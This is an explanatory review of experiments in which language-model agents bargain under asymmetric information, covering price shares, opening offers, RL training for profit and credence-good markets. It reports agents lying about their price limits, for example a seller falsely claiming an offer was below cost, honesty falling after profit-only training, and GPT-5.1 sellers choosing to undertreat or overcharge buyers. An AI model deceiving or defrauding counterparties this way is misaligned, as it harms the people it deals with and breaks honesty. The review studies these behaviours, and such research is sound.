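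An informed seller could have ignored the buyer's limit and bargained as an uninformed one does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then have kept about 47.3 percent of the surplus instead of 28.7, so at least 18.6 points of its shortfall came from error. This assumes that the buyers would have behaved the same way, but their prompts differed slightly, because only the buyers in the last condition learned that the seller was uncertain about them too.

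Being uninformed helped Qwen3.5-9B agents much more when they were sellers than when they were buyers. Buyers took 56 percent of the surplus when both sides knew both limits and 58 percent when only the seller did. Sellers' share rose from 43 percent to 64 percent when only the buyer knew both limits.

### The informed agents misled their counterparties

An informed agent can also try to profit by misrepresenting its own limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each conversation, along with both true limits, and score the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4.

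An honesty score of 0 means an outright lie about the agent's limit, 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 means withholding unhelpful facts without misleading anyone. The informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

On the credulity scale, a 2 means an agent weighs claims critically and tends to question those it can't check, and a 3 means it tends to trust them. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 when they faced an informed counterparty. When neither side knew the other's limit, the averages were lower, between 1.44 and 2.05.

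The researchers' price data show that the uninformed agents got the better deals, although these scores would suggest that the informed agents did well by misleading fairly trusting counterparties. In one passage, the researchers attribute the price differences to concessions by credulous, uninformed agents, which contradicts their own data. In their conclusion, they say instead that the false claims were not credible enough to move the price.

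The scores are only rough evidence. They come from a single model that also took part in the negotiations, and the researchers report no comparison with human raters. The credulity scale also mixes trust with generosity, since it runs from ruthlessly pursuing one's own interest to helping the counterparty at one's own expense. An agent could therefore score high for being polite, even if it believed nothing the counterparty said.

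The results also don't show whether lying helps a model get a larger share of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot each model's honesty against its average share, which is about 0.5 for all five models. Any model that bargains with a copy of itself and nearly always reaches a deal would average about half, because the two copies divide the surplus between them.

### Do extreme opening offers explain the result?

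Anchoring is the tendency of an initial number to pull later judgments toward it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side then conceded toward it.

The prompts gave the uninformed side a reason to open more aggressively. An uninformed rice seller knew only that the buyer's limit was between $2.10 and $3.00, so it could reasonably start near $3.00. An informed seller knew that this buyer would pay at most $2.50 and had little reason to ask for more. In a negotiation over bread in which neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller wrote in its private notes that it would open near the top of the buyer's range "to anchor, then concede slowly." It asked for $3.20 from a buyer whose limit was $2.64. It then told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, although its true limit was $1.32, and sold at $2.30.

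Suppose each side, given what it knows, opens at the most favorable price the other might accept, and the two then meet in the middle. With limits of $1.50 and $2.50, this rule gives prices close to those implied by Claude Sonnet 4.6's averages.

| Who knows both limits | Buyer opens | Seller opens | Price under the rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.98 |
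| Only the seller | $1.20 | $2.50 | $1.85 | $1.79 |
| Only the buyer | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.25 | $2.18 |
| Neither | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | $1.97 |

If no one accepts a loss, the rule moves the price in favor of the uninformed side by an average of 27 percent of the surplus across all possible limits. The five models' prices moved by 8 to 21 percent when the seller was informed and by 13 to 18 percent when the buyer was. Differences in opening offers are therefore large enough to explain the whole effect.

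Miceli-Barone and colleagues do not tabulate the opening offers, but they print five conversations between untrained models that lasted more than one round.

| Item | Opening offers | Midpoint of the openings | Midpoint of the true limits | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | $1.50 and $3.20 | $2.35 | $1.98 | $2.30 |
| Rice | $2.30 and $2.65 | $2.475 | $2.33 | $2.435 |
| Bananas | $1.20 and $2.10 | $1.65 | $1.60 | $1.55 |
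| Salt | $0.75 and $1.55 | $1.15 | $1.165 | $1.075 |
| Bottled water | $3.50 and $4.75 | $4.125 | $3.955 | $4.10 |

In all five cases, the final price was within 10 cents of the midpoint of the opening offers, and in four it was closer to that midpoint than to an equal split. The researchers chose these conversations to illustrate honesty and credulity, so the sample is not random.

An informed agent can concede even before it has seen an offer. In the bottled water negotiation, the buyer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, knew that the seller would accept $3.03 but opened at $3.50. It may have been aiming for a fair price. An agent that knows both limits can work out an equal split, and the models did split the surplus almost equally when both sides knew both limits. An uninformed agent can't work it out and tries to get as much as possible. If one side aims for half and the other for more,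 the first will usually end up with less than half. This explanation fits the prices as well as anchoring does, and both could contribute.

Other experiments support the general claim that opening offers matter. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran negotiations over 161 items from a collection of Craigslist bargaining dialogues, mostly with models from 2024. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open above its target price. They scored sellers from 0 (the lowest acceptable price) to 1 (the full target price). The instruction raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.98 for GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.78 for Llama 3. Warning the buyer about the tactic undid only about a sixth of the effect for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5, the model that gained most from the warning.

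Reasoning models were less susceptible in that study, but the uninformed side still got the better price with the newer reasoning models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers paid less when they made the first offer.

### Design features that favored the uninformed side

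In these negotiations a profitable deal always existed, and the uninformed side could work this out. The rice seller's range ended at $2.10, where the buyer's began, so a price of $2.10 would have suited every possible pair. A buyer could therefore hold out for less, knowing that a deal was possible. In many real markets, the ranges overlap and some pairs have nothing to gain from trading. An uninformed agent that makes extreme demands there may waste time on hopeless negotiations or walk away from a deal with a small surplus.

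The pricing rule also rewarded extreme offers. If the offers crossed, a seller who asked for 10 cents more raised the price by 5 cents. If they didn't cross, the agents tried again in the next round. Delay carried no penalty until the sixth round, and negotiations lasted only 2.3 to 4.8 rounds on average. An informed agent therefore couldn't show its strength by accepting a penalty for waiting, as it can in Grossman and Perry's model.

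But the midpoint rule makes an extreme opening profitable for either side, so it doesn't explain why the uninformed side would be the one to use it. An informed seller could have opened at $3.00 just as easily. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried alternating offers in preliminary tests and describe the results as qualitatively similar, which suggests that naming prices simultaneously was not essential.

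The researchers also used only ten of the cheapest of their 4,561 scenarios in these tests, although prices in the full set went up to $10,000. A model that concedes 20 cents on a bag of rice might bargain harder over a car. Every agent faced a copy of itself, so the results do not show whether a more stubborn counterparty would have got a different share.

### A supplier who knew the purchaser's budget

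Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that an informed seller could get the better deal. A supplier and a purchaser negotiated for up to ten rounds, with the supplier speaking first in each. They reached a deal only if both named the same price. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were 40 and 120 in one set of negotiations and 70 and 150 in the other, so the surplus was always 80.

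The purchaser never knew the supplier's cost. The researchers varied only what the supplier knew about the purchaser:

- control: nothing
- weak asymmetry: a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry
- moderate asymmetry: confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier
- high asymmetry: the purchaser's exact limit as well

The supplier did best when it knew the exact limit, taking 56 percent of the surplus in the first set and 68 percent in the second. Those shares correspond to prices of 84.80 and 124.40, compared with 80 and 110 under an equal split. Huang and colleagues write that the informed supplier started at a higher price and conceded less, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe their informed agents as doing the opposite.

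More information did not always help the supplier. The vague hint slightly lowered its share in the first set and raised it in the second. With moderate asymmetry in the second set, the agents almost never reached a deal. A supplier that knows the purchaser is desperate has a reason to push for a high price, but can't tell how high to go without knowing the purchaser's limit. This could explain the failed negotiations, although the researchers did not test it.

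With only three runs per condition, chance could explain much of this pattern. The researchers also note in a caption that their data don't show which group of runs belongs to which condition, so readers can't check the failed negotiations against the individual results. The shares cover only completed deals below the buyer's limit. A 56 percent share is also mild exploitation, since the buyer still kept 35.20 of the 80.

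### Knowledge helped the side that made the offer

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied who knew the limits and who made the first offer. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and again had each model bargain with a copy of itself. They drew the seller's cost and the buyer's value from a range of 20 to 100 and kept 15 pairs in which the value exceeded the cost. The agents took turns and had two, four or six messages in total. The last message could only accept or reject, so in two-message negotiations, one side made a single offer and the other answered it.

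When the seller went first in these two-message negotiations, giving the limits only to the seller raised its average gain for all ten models. When the buyer went first, the same knowledge left the seller's gain unchanged or reduced it for nine of the ten. A seller that can only accept or reject an offer has little use for the buyer's limit, since it already knows whether the offer covers its cost.

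In the baseline for this comparison, both sides knew that a profitable price existed but did not know each other's limits. In the one-sided condition, the buyer no longer knew that such a price existed, so the change in the seller's gain reflects the buyer's reduced knowledge as well as the seller's increased knowledge. The buyer also did not know that the seller had learned the buyer's limit.

When both sides knew both limits, the order of offers mattered even more. In two-message negotiations, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 percent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they answered one, close to the equilibrium result. In equilibrium, the first mover does equally well with six messages, because it also makes the last offer, in the fifth message. But GPT-5.1 sellers' share when moving first fell to 74.5 percent, while Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7 percent.

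Most other models moved closer to an equal split when they could exchange more messages. Erdogan and colleagues measure balance with a score that is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side takes everything; a 70–30 split scores 0.84. With two messages, agreements between GPT-6 Sol agents scored 0.06 on average, and those between Claude Opus 5.5 agents scored 0.24. With six messages, the averages were 0.83 and 0.92. These models made very one-sided offers when the counterparty couldn't make a counteroffer, so a general preference for fairness can't explain the more equal splits.

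The researchers also gave one side extra information in a double auction, in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price without exchanging messages. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough. Everyone knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. For all four models in this test, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only the sellers were given the exact values and costs, and fell when only the buyers were.

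This experiment, like the one with trades in cheap goods, used simultaneous offers and a midpoint price, so the midpoint rule alone does not make knowledge harmful. A likely explanation for the different results is that the auction had only one round, so an agent whose offer was too extreme lost the trade. An uninformed buyer had to leave a safety margin, while an informed seller could judge more precisely how much to ask for. Miceli-Barone's agents nearly always had another round in which to correct an extreme offer.

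### Knowing more can also prevent a deal

Full information made the double auctions less efficient for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains when participants knew only the rankings, but 64.1 percent when everyone knew all the exact values and costs. Sellers asked for more and buyers in most cases offered less. As a result, many pairs that could have profited from a trade failed to agree on a price.

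In bargaining, full information sometimes increased the number of deals. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached an agreement in 93.3 percent of negotiations when it had full information, compared with 70 percent when it knew only that a profitable price existed. But with full information, one side took most of the surplus, and the average balance score for agreements was 0.24, down from 0.84.

False claims could also prevent a deal. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its private notes, the seller had correctly calculated that the offer would give it a profit of 2.6. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26, close to its own limit of 26.6. The seller rejected that offer too, in the last message, and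 gave up a profit of 3.6.

Some failures had nothing to do with the counterparty's knowledge and could happen even to an agent that knew its own limit. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it lacked full information, but a safeguard blocked the deals. In one case, it agreed as the buyer to pay 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it, although its written explanation recommended rejecting the offer. The explanation contradicted the decision in 11 of the 13 cases, possibly because the required answer format put the decision before the reasoning.

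### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments in which one side knew more than the other.

| Experiment | How agents made offers | Cost of a rejected offer | Result for the informed side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cheap goods | Both at once, up to six rounds | None before the last round | Smaller share with all five models |
| Supplier and purchaser | Supplier first, up to ten rounds | None before the last round | At most 56 and 68 percent of the surplus |
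| Two messages, informed seller first | One offer, by the seller | The whole deal | Higher gain with all ten models |
| Two messages, uninformed buyer first | One offer, by the buyer | The whole deal | Same or lower gain with nine of ten models |
| Double auction | Both at once, one round | The whole trade | Larger share with all four models |

Informed agents profited most reliably when they could name a price only once. With several rounds and no penalty for delay, the uninformed side could make an extreme offer, see it fail and try again. This pattern fits the theory, in which an informed agent has the advantage only if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

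The supplier's success is harder to explain, because that experiment also allowed many rounds with no stated penalty for delay. The supplier always spoke first, so its opening price may have anchored the bargaining. The purchaser may also have known less than the rice buyers, who knew the lowest price any seller might accept and could open there. Huang and colleagues do not mention giving the purchaser a range for the supplier's cost. Three runs per condition are too few to distinguish these explanations from chance.

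The agents' instructions may also have affected the results. Erdogan and colleagues told their agents that they would get no reward for equality or fairness, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave theirs short personas, such as a market vendor seeking a modest profit. An informed agent playing that vendor may not use everything it knows. Liang and Xu found that the patience written into an agent's prompt had the largest single effect on how their agents divided the surplus.

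Results differ less between models than between experimental designs. Most of the models in *Who Should Know What?* are newer than those that traded the cheap goods, but its older models also gained from knowledge when they made the only offer. A direct test would run the same models in both designs, change one rule at a time and record every opening offer. It would also need agents trained to bargain for profit, since such training sharply changed the prices in Miceli-Barone's experiments.

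## Do more capable or specially trained counterparties turn knowledge into profit?

The informed agents that got the worse price in the trades over cheap goods may have bargained badly. If so, a more capable model, or one trained to bargain for profit, should gain from knowing something its counterparty doesn't. In one experiment, a trained agent did profit from its knowledge, but only against an untrained counterparty. More capable models also get better terms, but so far this seems to come from better bargaining in general rather than better use of private information. In the most relevant comparison, switching to a more capable model helped the uninformed side more than the informed side.

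### What knowing the demand is worth

Liang and Xu tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The seller considers the two equally likely. Ordering 80 units when demand is high creates an expected surplus of $2,161, and ordering 40 when it is low creates $961.

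The prompts state how patient each side is, as a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the agent's profit with each extra round. At a patience of 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as $90 if the agents agree in round two and as $81 in round three. A patient agent can afford to wait, so it should get more of the surplus. If both sides knew the demand and the buyer proposed first, the buyer's equilibrium share would be

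(1 − s)/(1 − b × s)

where b is the buyer's patience and s is the seller's. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published this kind of solution in 1982. If the seller proposes first, the buyer gets b times that share. With a patience of 0.9 on both sides, the buyer takes 52.6 percent when it proposes first and 47.4 percent when it doesn't.

The buyer's share averages 45.2 percent in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu computed for their game. The share would be 43.2 percent under Rubinstein's rule if the seller also knew the demand.

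Even this 2-point difference is not a real gain. It comes from low-demand buyers who reject the seller's opening offer and propose their own contract in round two. At a patience of 0.9, such a buyer gets 52.6 percent instead of 47.4, but the one-round delay reduces the value of that share to 47.4. The seller gets 47.4 percent a round later, which is worth 42.6, instead of 52.6 percent immediately. The seller therefore loses 10 points because of its ignorance, and the buyer gains nothing. Adding this one-round wait to Rubinstein's rule reproduces Liang and Xu's equilibrium shares to within about 0.2 points at every patience setting.

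The buyer gains so little from its secret because lying about its demand means ordering too few units. When a high-demand buyer proposes first and both sides have a patience of 0.9, an honest order for 80 units earns it $1,137. If it poses as a low-demand buyer, it pays slightly less per unit but has only 40 units to sell, so it earns $745. Posing is more profitable only at the lowest buyer patience in the experiment, 0.4, where it would raise the profit from $338 to $390. According to Liang and Xu's classification of the agents' reasoning, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones least often when the buyer's patience was low, which is when posing would have helped them.

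A buyer's share above 45.2 percent therefore doesn't measure how much the buyer gained from its knowledge. Measuring that directly would require negotiations in which both the buyer and the seller knew the demand, and none of the ten sets of negotiations were run that way.

### Capable models made fewer mistakes

The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Before counting the cost of delay, flagships created 98.9 percent of the possible surplus, mid-tier models 96.4 percent and baseline models 91.0 percent. Most of the shortfall came from agreeing on the wrong quantity, and the rest came from failed negotiations and contracts that lost money for one side.

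Loss-making contracts made up 19.2 percent of the baseline models' agreements, 0.6 percent of the mid-tier models' and none of the flagships'. Most of these losses fell on buyers, the better-informed side. Across all models, buyers lost money in 5.1 percent of agreements and sellers in 1.4 percent. A seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit, whereas a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit. Even if it sold every unit, it would take in $2,400, and its expected revenue was $2,161.

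The prompts told both sides not to accept a loss. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without extended reasoning, accepted one anyway in 36.2 and 20.0 percent of agreements, respectively. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that reasons at length, was 2.9 percent. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also among the oldest models in the test, so their age may explain the difference just as well as their lack of extended reasoning.

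Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check on every contract before a baseline model can accept it. The check uses only the profit formula and the agent's own information, so it works no matter what the counterparty knows. It can't detect poor contracts that are still profitable.

### Why capability did not predict who gained

Capability helps both sides find the right quantity, which increases the surplus and leaves more for each of them, but it can't get both sides a better price. When a model bargains with a copy of itself, the two sides are equally skilled, so how they divide the surplus mainly reflects the difference between the model's behavior as a buyer and as a seller.

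Buyers in these negotiations took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. In equilibrium they would take 45.2 percent. The most extreme case was the flagship Qwen3-Max, whose buyers took 91.4 percent. The next table adds negotiations between different companies' flagships. It gives the buyer's share in percent, and each figure is based on 240 negotiations.

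| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1 | 61.2 | 91.4 |

Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer against every seller, and the smallest share as a seller against every buyer. Its 91.4 percent as a buyer was therefore largely due to the Qwen seller giving way. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest of the three, partly because its buyers averaged 66.7 percent against the other companies' models. That average includes the weak Qwen sellers, which the Qwen buyers' average leaves out. Because the Qwen buyers held out, they needed more than four rounds to reach agreement with the other flagship models, and after the delay the agreements were worth only 52 to 57 percent of the possible surplus.

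Comparing GPT-5.2 with the less capable GPT-5-mini is a better test of skill, because the seller gets the larger share when either model plays itself. Upgrading the informed buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share from 41.9 to 52.3 percent against a GPT-5-mini seller and from 35.2 to 37.9 percent against a GPT-5.2 seller, an average gain of 6.6 percentage points. The same upgrade for the uninformed seller raised the seller's share from 58.1 to 64.8 percent against a GPT-5-mini buyer and from 47.7 to 62.1 percent against a GPT-5.2 buyer, an average gain of 10.6 percentage points.

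If better models profited mainly by exploiting private information, the buyer should have gained more from the upgrade than the seller. This evidence is limited, though, because the buyer's knowledge is worth almost nothing in equilibrium, so even a perfect bargainer would have had little to exploit. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, the agents agreed sooner, but the informed buyer's share did not change measurably.

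### The patience setting moved the price

The table shows how the buyer's share, in percent, changed with the patience numbers in the prompts. The full-information column comes from Rubinstein's rule.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Full information | Equilibrium when only the buyer knows demand | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 51.3 |
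| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 40.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 70.9 |

The models responded in the right direction but too weakly. Between the last two rows, the equilibrium share rises by 78 points, but the models' share rises by only 31. Impatient buyers got far more than theory predicts because patient sellers did not use their advantage, although the prompt told them about it.

Liang and Xu's statistical model explained only 15 percent of the variation in buyer shares. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, and model tier for 8 percent. The statistical model did not include the company that made the agent as a variable.

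A company can set its agent's patience to any level, regardless of the real cost of delay. When delay cost 10 percent per round, the truthful setting of 0.9 was best on average for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower setting. When delay cost 30 percent, seven of the nine did better as sellers with an exaggerated patience of 0.9. Some of these differences may be luck, because Liang and Xu used the same negotiations to pick the best of three settings and to measure its gain. The counterparty also saw the setting, so the experiment does not show what would happen if it were private.

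### Training an informed agent for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested directly whether training helps an informed agent use what it knows. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, with its extended reasoning turned off to save computing time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful behavior more likely. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 negotiations, and the training compared the attempts by rank.

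In one set of runs, the researchers trained a buyer that knew both limits against an untrained, uninformed Qwen3-8B seller. In another, they trained an informed seller against an untrained, uninformed buyer. They trained with GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they restrict the size of each model update, then tested the trained agents in all four information conditions.

The table shows how much training changed the trained agent's profit, in percentage points of the surplus. Negotiations without a deal count as zero.

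| Who knows both limits | Trained buyer, GRPO | Trained buyer, CISPO | Trained seller, GRPO | Trained seller, CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trained agent | +34.1 | +37.4 | +31.3 | +18.4 |
| Both agents | +21.8 | +21.5 | +37.0 | +29.5 |
| Neither agent | +14.1 | +9.5 | −10.2 | −28.4 |
| Only the untrained agent | +12.7 | +10.3 | −5.5 | −4.2 |

Training was much more profitable when the trained agent knew its counterparty's limit. Trained sellers got higher prices in every condition, by 33 to 49 percent of the surplus, but their profits fell when they didn't know the buyer's limit, probably because they had learned to demand more from every buyer and lost deals when they asked for too much. Sellers who knew the limit would have known how much they could ask for.

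The sizes of the sellers' gains are uncertain because the reported profits don't match the reported number of deals. Every completed deal creates one full surplus, so the two sides' combined profit should fall only as fast as the number of deals. When the sellers trained, deals fell by 13 points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO, but combined profit fell by about 20 and 48. The figures still show the sellers gaining and losing in the same places under both methods.

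The untrained buyers lost more than the trained sellers gained. Against the CISPO seller, their average profit fell from 63 percent of the surplus to slightly below zero, because the average price was a little above their limit. A profit check would have blocked the purchases above that limit.

The trained agents faced a very weak opponent. In one negotiation over 5 kilograms of salt, an untrained Qwen3-8B buyer offered its full limit of $6.17 in the first round. Large gains against such a buyer don't show that the same training would work against a leading model.

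Honesty scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, also fell in the training condition, by about 0.35 for buyers and between 0.44 and 0.72 for sellers. Nothing in the reward favored lying, so the change came from training on profit alone. The better prices did not necessarily come from lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that some trained agents still sent bland messages and changed only their offers, which became more extreme.

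### When both sides had the training

The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself, in all four information conditions. When both sides used the trained model, prices were generally better for the seller than in negotiations between untrained agents, and the split was not equal.

When only the buyer knew both limits, training both sides raised prices by 19 percent of the surplus with GRPO and 22 percent with CISPO. When only the seller knew them, GRPO produced no clear change and CISPO lowered prices by 4 percent. Training therefore strengthened the uninformed seller and left the informed one no better off, much as in the negotiations between untrained agents.

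Some of the surplus disappeared because the agents closed fewer deals. With CISPO and an informed buyer, sellers gained 15 points and buyers lost 22, so total profit fell from 90 to 83 percent of the possible surplus. In the paper's main text, the largest drop with two trained agents is 14 points, but in its appendix, a loss of that size is listed for negotiations where only the seller used the trained model.

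### Holding out or closing the deal

Training can also make an agent accept offers too readily. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to bargain over 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Neither side knew the other's limit, and in about 35 percent of cases no profitable deal existed. The agents could look up past prices. They made offers through commands separate from their messages, so it was always clear which prices were binding.

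The models first learned to imitate selected negotiations between language models. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. They then trained with GRPO against a fixed leading model, which brought the number of deals back up but reversed part of the gain in their share of the surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which was the same for walking away from a hopeless negotiation as for accepting a losing deal. They propose an explicit penalty for losses and a wider range of training opponents. In Miceli-Barone's experiments, where a profitable deal always existed, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on sellers, who got higher prices but closed fewer deals.

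The same researchers found that bargaining skill brings profit even when neither side has an information advantage. They ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its reasoning model o3. The best performer opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions. It won the largest share of the surplus and reached deals at the highest rate. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst on both measures.

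### Better agents with the same information

The clearest evidence that skill helps an agent even without extra information comes from *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's report on the trial in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent with a $100 budget. The agents negotiated for a week on Slack.

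Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees carried out only the deals from one all-Opus market, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between the models therefore relies on deals that nobody carried out, although they involved real belongings and the participants didn't know at the time which market would count.

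Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

An agent worked from the same interview whether it ran on Haiku or Opus, so switching to Opus gave it no new facts. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that people with better goods got the better agents. Anthropic cautions that Opus may have been better at picking out promising deals, in which case the price differences overstate its advantage in bargaining. Sellers knew more than buyers about the condition of their goods, and Opus may have made better use of that knowledge. The experiment can't separate this from general skill, because it didn't vary what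 the agents knew.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for that. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

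## What do language-model buyers lose when only the seller knows the quality?

Sticking to a price limit can protect an agent haggling over rice from losses, but not a buyer who can't see an item's quality. In experiments with hidden quality, language-model sellers often cheat, and buyers protect themselves only crudely. Buyers tend to refuse high prices but seldom work out what the seller would gain by cheating them.

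Experimenters record what sellers say they would do, what sellers do and what buyers lose, and these can differ widely. A seller may say it will defraud buyers but never do it, or may choose to cheat every customer but harm no one because it has no customers.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons, which have hidden defects. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer. Every sale would create a surplus, but only the owners know which cars are lemons, and asking prices don't reveal it because lemon owners ask as much as everyone else. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of how people choose AI systems of unknown quality, therefore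 uses a single market price.

The average car is worth $6,500 to a buyer. At that price, the owners of good cars keep them, so a buyer who pays it gets a lemon and loses $3,500. A buyer who foresees this avoids the loss by paying at most $3,000, but then only lemons sell, and nobody gets the $2,000 gain from the sale of each good car. Good cars would sell only if they made up at least five sevenths of the total, because the average car would then be worth at least $8,000 to a buyer, which is enough for their owners to sell. The acquiring-a-company game has the same adverse selection, with a continuous range of qualities instead of two.

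### Services that buyers can't judge

The buyer of a lemon eventually discovers the defects. With a credence good, such as a repair or a medical treatment, the buyer often can't judge the service even after paying for it. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it really needed a new gearbox. The seller makes the diagnosis and also provides the treatment, and can profit from this in three ways:

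- undertreatment: giving a cheap treatment that doesn't solve a serious problem
- overtreatment: giving an expensive treatment for a minor problem
- overcharging: giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran such markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and gained $10 if the seller solved it. Sellers could provide a cheap treatment, which cost them $2 and solved only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost them $6 and solved both kinds. They posted a price for each treatment, learned every buyer's problem, and decided which treatment to give each buyer and how much to charge. The buyers then saw the posted prices and either picked a seller or stayed out and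 received $1.60.

A selfish seller earns most by giving every buyer the cheap treatment and charging the high price, P. A buyer who expects this has a 50 percent chance of gaining $10, so the average gain after paying P is $5 − P. The buyer does better by staying out unless P is $3.40 or less.

Erlei and Meub also tested two protections. Under verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they received, so the seller has to charge the price posted for it. This rules out overcharging and lets buyers infer the seller's incentives from the prices. A seller who charges $3 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one earns $1 on either and has no reason to cheat, but a seller who charges $4 and $7 earns more on the cheap treatment. Under liability, the seller has to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. In equilibrium, buyers earn $2 each with no protection and $5 with either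 protection.

### Buyers looked at the price but not at the incentive

In one-round markets where buyers had no protection, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective set a low price of about $5 and a high price of about $8. They chose to defraud every buyer by providing the cheap treatment at the high price, but no buyers came. Buyers would have lost $3 on average by buying, so in staying out they discounted for hidden quality as theory advises. They lost only the gain they could have made from an honest seller.

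The results under verifiability suggest that the buyers had not reasoned about fraud. The same sellers set prices of about $4 and $7, which made undertreatment more profitable, yet every buyer entered the market. Their expected gain was $1, less than the $1.60 for staying out. When the researchers told sellers to maximize their own payoff, the sellers set prices of about $5 and $9, which gave equal profits on both treatments. No buyers entered, although an honest seller at those prices would have given them an average gain of $3. Staying out turned out to be wise, because these sellers mostly chose to undertreat anyway. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers responded to the level of the prices and ignored the profit on each treatment.

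With liability, every buyer took part, but prices did not fall. Sellers with no stated objective asked about $8 for either treatment, so buyers gained about $2 instead of the $5 they would earn in equilibrium.

### Repeated dealings lowered prices but not fraud

In a longer version, the same agents met for 16 rounds and could see their own past results. In some markets, buyers could also recognize sellers they had dealt with before, which gave each seller a private reputation with each buyer. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets per condition and compared the results with those of a 2011 experiment in which people played nearly the same game. The table shows results for sellers with no stated objective.

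| Protection | Players | Buyers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Average price | Buyer's earnings per round | Earnings with an even mix of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People | 73% | 73% | $5.35 | $1.21 | $1.16 |
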